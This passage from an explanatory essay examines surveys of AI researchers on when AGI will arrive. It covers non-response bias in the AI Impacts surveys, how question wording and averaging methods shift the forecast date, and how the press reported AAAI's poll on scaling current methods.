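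OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third rounds, and GPT-4 a few months later. Researchers probably changed their forecasts after seeing what these systems could do. But the third round also drew on six venues instead of two, and some of the shift could have come from this change in who was asked. AI Impacts says the wider pool gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, but this is only indirectly reassuring because researchers who agree about the risk may still expect different dates. The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because both rounds used the same six venues. Even so, AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals between those rounds, and the response rate was lower in the later one.

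The dates imply less confidence than the trend suggests. An even chance by 2042 leaves the same chance that it takes longer. The date also depends on the question. When AI Impacts asked in the same round about automating every occupation, the 50% year was 2098. Grace wrote in 2022 that quoting the HLMI figure alone was a biased choice for this reason.

### How far individuals disagree

The aggregate forecast is a single curve, but individual researchers' forecasts vary widely. AI Impacts reconstructed a curve for each respondent in 2022 and plotted them together. For almost any combination of year and probability, at least one person's curve passed close to that point. In 2023, AI Impacts again reported that individuals "disagreed a lot".

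The 2023 aggregate forecast shows some of the uncertainty, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance only by 2047. A one-in-ten chance within about four years is far from a prediction that HLMI will arrive by then, but most governments would take the same chance of a comparably large flood seriously.

A minority of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave very late dates. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the late dates raised the mean to 2081. Seven of the 170 respondents said the probability would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. These answers directly address whether AGI will ever arrive, a question that ESPAI's fitted curves handle badly. Few of these experts thought human-level AI would probably never arrive, though a substantial minority did not consider its arrival nearly certain.

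In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace argues that because experts give such different answers to the same question, most of them must be fairly inaccurate. She adds that this doesn't settle whether their combined judgement is accurate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out across many forecasters, but only if the errors are mostly independent. Researchers who read the same papers and were surprised by the same chatbot may well be wrong in the same direction.

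Respondents may also not have taken the definition of HLMI literally. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, the typical answer was 10%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that this makes no sense, since a machine that beats people at everything would be vastly better from the first day. Respondents may have been imagining something closer to parity with people. In that case, 2042 is a date for weaker AI than the definition describes, and AI that meets the definition would come later.

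### Who answered, and who didn't

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys has fallen in every round, from 21% to 10%, so the researchers who reply could hold quite different views from those who don't.

Even a small difference in willingness to reply can skew a survey's results. In a hypothetical field, half the researchers expect HLMI before 2050 and half expect it later. If 12% of the first group and 8% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 10%, and 60% of the replies come from people with early dates. The answers alone would not show that this group was overrepresented.

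Critics have raised non-response bias mostly about the survey's findings on extinction risk. The title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is typical of the hostile coverage of the 2023 round. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum reader called lilly objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently if they had. The dates could be biased in the same way, since someone who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly has less reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey.

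AI Impacts replies first that the response rate is ordinary. It cites Hamilton, who in 2003 found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, the 15% rate in 2023 was good for a survey of its size, and the 10% rate in 2024 was about what one would expect. This answers the charge that AI Impacts ran the survey badly, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical, because the researchers who replied may still differ from those who didn't.

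Its evidence on people who quit partway is stronger. AI Impacts shows each person a random selection of questions so that it can ask more in total, which is why only a fraction of respondents answered certain questions. Some critics had assumed the rest skipped them. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of people answered each ordinary question they saw. If the subject matter repelled sceptics, more of them should have left when they reached it. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages.

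AI Impacts tried to limit bias from researchers who never opened the survey by paying respondents $50, sending many reminders and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which is a sensible way to avoid attracting people who worry about extinction. This wording does less to prevent bias in the dates, because people with strong views about AGI timelines like to discuss the future of AI progress.

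Recognising Grace or the organisations behind the survey might also have affected whether people responded. In 2022 she sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% for every logo she tried. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

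The most persuasive reply to concerns about who responded is that the finding about risk does not depend on people who were already worried about AI. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else, 5%. The comparison doesn't show that the two groups agree about when HLMI will arrive, though the small number of people with a particular interest limits how far they alone could shift the date.

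In 2023 AI Impacts looked up details of many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and as a group they expected HLMI sooner. A balanced sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

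In the first round, in 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Nobody has a good explanation for such a large gap, but it shows that survey results can depend heavily on which researchers reply.

AI Impacts concedes that some bias probably remains and suggests measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ. If the larger payment brought in busy or sceptical researchers who gave later dates, the ordinary sample would be skewed towards early ones. AI Impacts also added a link to the 2024 invitations so that people could explain why they declined. Twelve of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two said that one of their reasons was to prevent possible consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

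Some critics reject the exercise altogether, arguing that even experts have no technical basis for predicting AI decades ahead. AI Impacts largely accepts this, calling the forecasts rough estimates and saying there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It defends the survey by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing. Deciding whether to regulate AI now or wait already involves a forecast, and it is better to base that on the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than on the unstated guess of one official. That is a good reason to run the survey, but not a reason to put more trust in the 2042 date.

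### The missing company researchers

For a claim about the industry, the most important gap in the sample is staff at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its names. A researcher who worked on an unpublished model throughout 2023 would not have been on the list for 2024.

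Company researchers may well expect faster progress than the academics who make up the sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few interviews and a person can doubt explosive self-improvement and still expect HLMI by 2035.

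Adding a modest number of the missing staff wouldn't change the result drastically. Suppose 100 people from the leading companies joined a survey of 1,000, and all of them named a year earlier than the current median. The new median would be the answer previously at the 45th percentile. With answers this scattered, the median could become a few years earlier, but it would not move from 2042 to 2028.

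*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that expert surveys may over-represent optimists. This was plainly true of the AGI conferences, but it is less obviously true of ESPAI, which invites everyone who published at a venue, including people who work on narrow technical problems and have never thought much about AGI. AI Impacts has identified two gaps in its sample, researchers educated in Asia and staff at the leading companies, and including more of either group would probably make the date earlier. If optimists are over-represented, the true date is later, but nobody has measured the size of that bias.

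Portfolio notes that ESPAI's sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole. If "the industry" means the companies building the most advanced systems, most of the responses would have come from people outside it even if everyone AI Impacts invited had responded.

### A small poll from October 2026

A much smaller poll gives some idea of what published researchers think now. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online in early October 2026, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that no journal had reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"), their answers on AGI were:

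| When AGI arrives | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |
| All other answers | 30.1% |

About two-thirds therefore thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That is far earlier than ESPAI's 2042, but the two surveys asked very different questions. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition leaves out physical work, sets no limit on cost and requires only a wide range of tasks, whereas HLMI requires every task. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, each of the larger percentages could be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

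The researchers' disagreement about whether AGI already exists may be the more telling result. Over a fifth of them thought it had already been built, while most of the others thought it was still to come, even though all of them had been given the same definition and could try the same public models.

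## How question wording and averaging change the date

The ESPAI surveys can show how much question wording matters because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question, which should spread optimists and sceptics evenly across the groups. Comparing Cybernews's results with those of AI Impacts can't show this, because the two questioned different people using different definitions.

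Careless drafting is unlikely to explain why answers vary with the wording. Before each survey, AI Impacts had test respondents answer the questions while explaining aloud what they thought each one meant. It still found in early rounds that phrasing affected the answers, and it has kept all the versions since.

### Every task or every occupation

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the date most. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and another about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The first question received 1,714 answers and the second 774. A similar gap between the forecast dates has appeared in every round of the survey, and Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't fully explain it.

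| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than half a century after the point when machines can do every task. The gap is puzzling because machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, since machines might fill every existing job and still fail at some task that no job requires.

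The direction of the trend also depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely changed, moving one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The FAOL change, taken alone, would suggest that researchers had become much more doubtful.

One possible explanation is the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which only the HLMI group received. The size of the gap makes it possible to check roughly how much disruption the FAOL group would have to expect. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 calculations and found that the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051. The HLMI curve had already passed 50% by then. Suppose both groups had the same technology in mind and differed only in allowing for disruption:

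chance of FAOL by 2051 = chance of HLMI by 2051 if nothing disrupts science × chance that no disruption has prevented it

If the first factor is just over 50%, the second must be just under 40% to give 20%. Respondents would have to think that a disaster or ban will more likely than not have held AI back by mid-century. Some may think so, but it seems unlikely that the typical machine learning researcher does. Respondents also answered questions about individual jobs without the instruction, and still gave fairly early dates for some. Even in the version of the question that produces later dates, the median answer for retail salespeople was a 50% chance by 2043.

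The questions that came before FAOL may have had more influence. Grace and colleagues first asked this group about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked for an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and when that would happen, before asking about all occupations. Respondents who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all occupations, because that date depends on the last one. "Every task" in the HLMI question also depends on the hardest case, but the HLMI group had no such prompt and may have pictured an ordinary task. AI Impacts could test this by asking some of the FAOL group only the final question.

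In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues offered two further explanations for the gap, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents might think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They might also take "full automation" to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although both questions told them to ignore adoption. The 2025 journal version includes neither explanation in its main discussion of the gap.

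The jobs that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated count somewhat against the idea that they were thinking of physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management and the arts were also in the top five. Of these, only healthcare involves a lot of skilled handwork. If doubts about robots had driven the late dates, more respondents would probably have named plumbers and electricians. Many apparently thought that work like their own would be among the hardest to automate.

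Some respondents may have misread FAOL as a question about adoption, and this explanation is harder to dismiss because specialists have made the same mistake. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excludes deployment. Adoption often takes decades, so this misreading could account for a large part of the gap, but nobody has measured how many respondents made it.

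Grace and colleagues also estimated the date without using either definition. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another twenty to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because each projection covers a single area, and machines could reach human level in most areas long before they could do everything.

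### Naming a year or naming a probability

The other experiment changes only the form of the answer, asking half the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. For HLMI, as AI Impacts describes it, the first group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the second group estimated the chance 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey.

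Both formats ask for points on the same curve, so it shouldn't matter which one a respondent gets. The median raw answers for HLMI in 2023, from Adamczewski, show that it does:

| Fixed probabilities: years until HLMI reaches this chance | Fixed years: chance of HLMI within this time |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap was about the same after Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves. The 50% point was 17 years away when the question fixed the probability and 34 when it fixed the number of years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

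The effect also appears with nearer, more ordinary milestones. For retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. Among respondents given fixed years, the median answer for 2043 was exactly 50%, so about half put the chance lower.

Nobody has established why fixed years produce later dates. One possibility is that asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year. A respondent who doubts it has to enter an enormous number, whereas one given fixed years can enter 0%. Many did this for FAOL, where the median chance of full automation within ten years was zero. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may also suggest that these are the sensible dates to consider, and someone who had been thinking of five years may adjust towards them.

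The gap between tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) appears in both question formats, so the format does not explain it. When respondents were given a 50% probability and estimated the number of years, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. When they were given 20 years and estimated the probability, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. That is reasonable, but it makes 2047 partly a product of the survey's design. They could have used only one format, as many surveys do, and reported 2040 or 2057 from the same researchers in the same month. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023, which attracted much more attention.

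The evidence that forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023 is stronger than the evidence for any particular date. AI Impacts used both question formats in both rounds, so the format can't have caused the change. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Grace and colleagues accept that these effects count against the forecasts' accuracy. If small changes in a question move the answer a long way, the answer to any one version is a poor guide to the truth, even when averaged over thousands of people. They cite an extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the way a question is asked evidently affects their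 answers too.

### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates ESPAI's headline date of 2047 from curves it fits to each respondent's three answers. The curves allow it to combine the survey's two answer formats, since "20 years" and "30%" can't be averaged directly. For each calendar year, it averages the probabilities from all the curves. These averages form the aggregate forecast, which crosses 50% in 2047.

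Here is the calculation for three imaginary respondents, A, B and C, with straight lines between the points in place of fitted curves:

| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 25% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

The average is still a little short of 50% in 2050. It rises by 21.7 percentage points over the next fifty years and needs only 3.3 of them, so it crosses 50% after about

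3.3 ÷ 21.7 × 50 ≈ 8 years,

in 2058. None of the three gave that year. A's even chance falls in 2035 and B's in 2050, and C is still at 30% when the century ends.

Taking the median of the three answers at each point, instead of the average, gives a 50% year of 2050, because B's answer is always in the middle. A third method is to average the respondents' 50% years. C's 50% year has to be guessed, but if C's line continued at the same slope, it would reach 50% in 2150, and the average of 2035, 2050 and 2150 is 2078. The same three people's answers therefore give 2050, 2058 or 2078, depending on the method.

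Now suppose C decides AGI is impossible and gives 0% for every year. The median remains 2050. The average of the probabilities falls to 43.3% for 2050 and 58.3% for 2100, and crosses 50% in 2072. The average of the years can no longer be calculated, because C's probability never reaches 50%.

Adamczewski found that the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000, although the median was 70. A few people had entered extremely large numbers. Averaging years is therefore useless for these surveys, and the practical choice is between the mean and the median of the probabilities.

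Some forecasting researchers prefer to combine forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight than an ordinary average does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, a tenth of the original forecast, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, while the other method's result falls to about 1.0%. This method doesn't work well on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depended heavily on where he set the limit.

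### Which choices move the result

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data tests these choices one at a time. AI Impacts published it on its website. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an AI Impacts post sometimes mistaken for another reanalysis, is a short announcement of it.

He objects first to the curves. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The original analysis chose the curve that minimised the squared errors,

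(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where each p is a probability the respondent gave and each q is the curve's value at the same point. This formula treats an error near 100% like an equal error near 50%. For one respondent, who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, but a one-in-ten doubt has become one in five thousand. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He recommends minimising the log loss, the sum over the three points of

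−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

which imposes a heavy penalty for nearly eliminating someone's doubt. He also replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

The aggregate forecast hardly moved after all this. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and even the bad ones made little difference once he averaged them with the rest. He tried several other families of curves and got the same result. Outsiders can't inspect all the mathematics behind his flexible curves, which are proprietary, but this matters little because ordinary curves give nearly the same answer. Small changes in data cleaning also have small effects, and Grace and colleagues explain that such changes, along with some to their code, are why the date from the 2022 survey appears as both 2059 and 2060.

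Merging the two main questions had a much larger effect. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combined their answers with equal weight. He also used the median instead of the mean.

| 2023 forecast | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

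(His rerun of the original method puts the FAOL date at 2110, six years before the published one.)

Merging the two questions accounts for nearly all of the 26-year shift in the 50% year, from 2047 to 2073. When he kept the questions separate, his method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones. Using the median instead of the mean mostly makes the group appear more certain. The original curves reach 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL by 2110, so a mean of the merged answers would be about 65%, while the median has already passed 80%. The merged forecast therefore covers a narrower span of years than either original forecast, even though the respondents disagreed by decades.

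For the invented respondents, the mean is 25% and the median 20% in 2035, but by 2100 the mean is 68% and the median 80%. The mean includes C's doubts at every date, while the median doesn't depend on how far C is from the others. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted, and he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether it is applied to probabilities or to years.

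For FAOL, neither method describes a typical respondent. For dates such as 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who put the probability near 0% and another who put it near 100%. An average of about 50% for such a group hides that most respondents are fairly sure either that FAOL will have happened by then or that it won't have.

He argues for merging the answers because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever AI Impacts does, so it should offer one that includes both questions, or else people will pick whichever date suits them. He also points out that AI Impacts already merges the answers from fixed years and fixed probabilities, which also differ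 a great deal.

If the FAOL group was thinking about adoption, or about one occupation that is hard to automate, then the merged date of 2073 falls between the answers to two different questions and answers neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging the two sets of answers. Publishing both dates with the exact wording of each question is clumsier but loses less information. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, but the 2024 dates that Portfolio reports are still separate.

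His least controversial recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. The shaded band on AI Impacts' charts is a confidence interval for the average, which is narrow because so many people replied. A casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which is far wider. Even among people asked in the same format, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. Respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "A lot".

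### Pooling thousands of predictions

Some reviews go much further than merging two questions. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, has published one that pools thousands of predictions from sources that define AGI differently. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but only if the guesses are about the same quantity. A forecast of AI that passes for human in conversation and a forecast of AI that does every job are about different events, so the midpoint between their dates isn't an estimate of either.

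The result also depends on arbitrary choices in survey design. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned more people to the HLMI question than to the FAOL question, so more than twice as many answered it. Averaging the two 50% years, weighted by the number of respondents, gives about 2068. If AI Impacts had reversed the group sizes, the same two years would have averaged to about 2095.

Including old predictions causes a similar problem. Averaging the 2016 and 2024 forecasts for HLMI doesn't improve the estimate of what researchers believe, because it mixes in a view the field has since abandoned. When opinion is moving in one direction, an average of all past forecasts lags behind current opinion.

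Adamczewski's merger avoids most of these faults. The two questions he combined are close in meaning, AI Impacts put them to randomly chosen members of the same sample in the same month, and he weighted them equally. A larger and more mixed collection of predictions can still be useful as a catalogue if each entry keeps its definition, date and probability. Readers can then compare similar predictions, which they cannot do once a reviewer has reduced them all to a single year.

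## Polls on whether current methods will reach AGI

ESPAI asks researchers for dates and probabilities. Other polls ask whether they agree with statements about AGI, such as that scaling up current methods will produce it. These polls test the claim that the industry already knows how to build AGI, which ESPAI's dates don't address. But they don't show when researchers expect AGI, and journalists have often treated doubts about current methods as doubts that AGI will arrive.

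### What 76% of respondents doubted

The most quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. Francesca Rossi, then its president, recruited 24 experienced researchers to review the state of the field, and the society surveyed its wider community for their report, AAAI (2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

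Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were corporate researchers. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and more than half lived in North America. The result therefore mostly reflects academic opinion and provides little evidence of what staff at the companies building the largest models think.

The 76% probably represents far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, such as robots. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had answers from 36% and warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. If the share for the AGI questions was in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and 76% of that is roughly 110 to 200. People with strong opinions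 about AGI, for or against, were probably the most likely to choose that theme.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% of the survey's respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Many favoured adding symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI dominated the field when AAAI was founded in 1979, so AAAI members may favour it more than the people who train today's largest models do.

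### Doubting a method and doubting arrival

A researcher who thinks scaling will fail can still expect AGI fairly soon. Suppose Elena, an invented researcher, gives current methods a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2045 if developers simply scale them up. She also sees a 40% chance that scaling will not have worked by then but that some new approach will have. Her chance of AGI by 2045 is

0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6,

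or 60%. She would tell AAAI that scaling is "unlikely" to succeed, and ESPAI that AGI will probably arrive within twenty years.

Demis Hassabis holds a similar combination of views. At Davos in January 2026, he said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and Fortune (2026) presented him as doubting that large language models lead to human-level intelligence. Four months later, he predicted AGI around 2030. Yann LeCun went further at Davos and said a completely different approach is needed, but he too expects machines to match people eventually. Both might have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question.

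The AAAI report as a whole does not dismiss AGI. Its chapter on embodied AI says that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an intelligent agent that performs at human level across a broad range of tasks, and that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to reaching or surpassing that level. The survey respondents may not share the chapter's view.

Doubts about current methods still matter for timing. Developers can't schedule a scientific discovery the way they can plan a bigger data centre, so a researcher who thinks AGI requires one should usually give later dates, or at least a wider range. The 76% figure also conflicts directly with Greg Brockman's claim about text models. The survey offers little support for saying "the industry is confident" if that means AI researchers generally trust current methods to reach AGI.

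*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites another AAAI result, in which 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly when asked to choose between them. This answer is about what researchers should aim for, and someone could choose it because they think AGI is impossible or because they think it is close and dangerous.

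### How the press changed the question

Journalists changed the meaning of AAAI's statement when they reworded it. TechSpot said it was about "adding more computing power and data" to current models. The Decoder ran a headline about language models, and Brookings cited the figure as evidence of doubts about an approach that relies on predicting the next word. AAAI's phrase, "current AI approaches", covers more than language models and could include, for example, robots that learn by trial and error.

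These narrower versions are fairly harmless, because someone who doubts that scaling up all current approaches will produce AGI should also doubt that scaling up one of them will.

Other reports drew conclusions that the answers don't support. Gizmodo wrote that the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". Landymore, writing for Futurism, called the result a "resounding rebuff" to the technology industry. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, contrasted the figure with company leaders' claims that AI is about to surpass people. That contrast is fair when a leader says that current methods will be enough, but misleading when a leader gives only a date, because AAAI's question wasn't about timing.

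### Methods that became common afterwards

AAAI surveyed its community sometime between summer 2024, when the panel began work, and March 2025, when it published the report. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, were then very new. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The AAAI report describes work on "large reasoning models" as research towards more reliable reasoning. Reasoning models have since become standard, and developers have built them into agents that use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

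AAAI's wording leaves open whether any of this counts as scaling. Reasoning models use more computing power, both in training and while answering, which fits TechSpot's version of the question. But rewarding a model for correct answers differs from training it to predict more text, and a respondent could reasonably call it a new method. Tool use is also hard to classify, because a language model that sends part of a problem to a calculator or a planning program combines a neural network with symbolic software, which is close to what many of AAAI's respondents wanted.

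If a company built AGI from such a system, people who had said scaling would fail could still claim to be right because of the added tools and training, and those who disagreed could claim the same because of the enormous amount of computing power. A new poll could avoid this by specifying the methods, for instance by asking whether AGI will need a technique that no leading developer used in 2026.

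### Is AGI "inevitable"?

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers about the arrival of AGI instead of the methods that might produce it. Their paper is dated March 2026, but they ran the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers posted since 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review, and emailed a random selection of 99,516. They chose arXiv partly because it is popular with researchers outside universities.

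O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses and believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited (5,318 people) finished it, and the answers analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. The researchers did not pay participants and offered the questions only in English. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

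They asked how far respondents agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 51% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 25% |
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 24% |

More than twice as many respondents agreed as disagreed, so the survey doesn't support the idea that most researchers doubt AGI will come. It also doesn't show the "wide consensus" Sundar Pichai described, since nearly half didn't agree.

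The question did not define AGI, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out. Someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving might disagree that it is "inevitable" because 95% is not certainty. Others might object to the word because it suggests that society has no choice, as the AI Now Institute does. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which biases the results toward agreement. O'Donovan and colleagues could have measured this bias by asking half the sample whether they agreed that AGI may never be built.

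O'Donovan and colleagues ran the survey mainly to test whether the best-known voices in AI speak for researchers. They argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. When they asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each far more common. This is good evidence that researchers' concerns are broader than the public debate implies, although 3% somewhat understates worry about very powerful AI, because the coders counted loss of control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Together with these, the total is about 10%, or less if some answers fell under several headings. Respondents whose greatest worry is misinformation may also think a catastrophe is quite possible.

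About 10% of respondents who didn't think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who speak for the field could be unrepresentative if the most enthusiastic are also the most likely to join the leading companies or talk to journalists.

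Not all company researchers were enthusiastic, however. Seven percent named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of researchers elsewhere. The difference is small and the firms were of every kind, so it is little guide to opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is some evidence that not everyone in industry believes what its executives say.

### What 103 answers can show

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about two-thirds of the 103 respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. But Playtech reports that 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

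These percentages can be turned back into numbers of people. Fifty-four respondents wanted a breakthrough, and 68 said that AGI exists already or will arrive within five years. Since there were only 103 respondents, at least

54 + 68 − 103 = 19

of them must have given both answers. At least 19 of these researchers, then, believed that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and also that it is no more than five years away, if it isn't here already. Only four respondents said that AGI can't be achieved, so at least 50 of the 54 who wanted a breakthrough did not rule it out.

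Twenty-three respondents said AGI exists, but only 20 said current methods are sufficient for it, so at least three thought someone had built AGI without being sure that existing methods could build it. They may have answered carelessly, or meant different things by AGI in the two questions. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?") takes the disagreement over whether AGI exists as a sign that researchers still don't agree on its definition.

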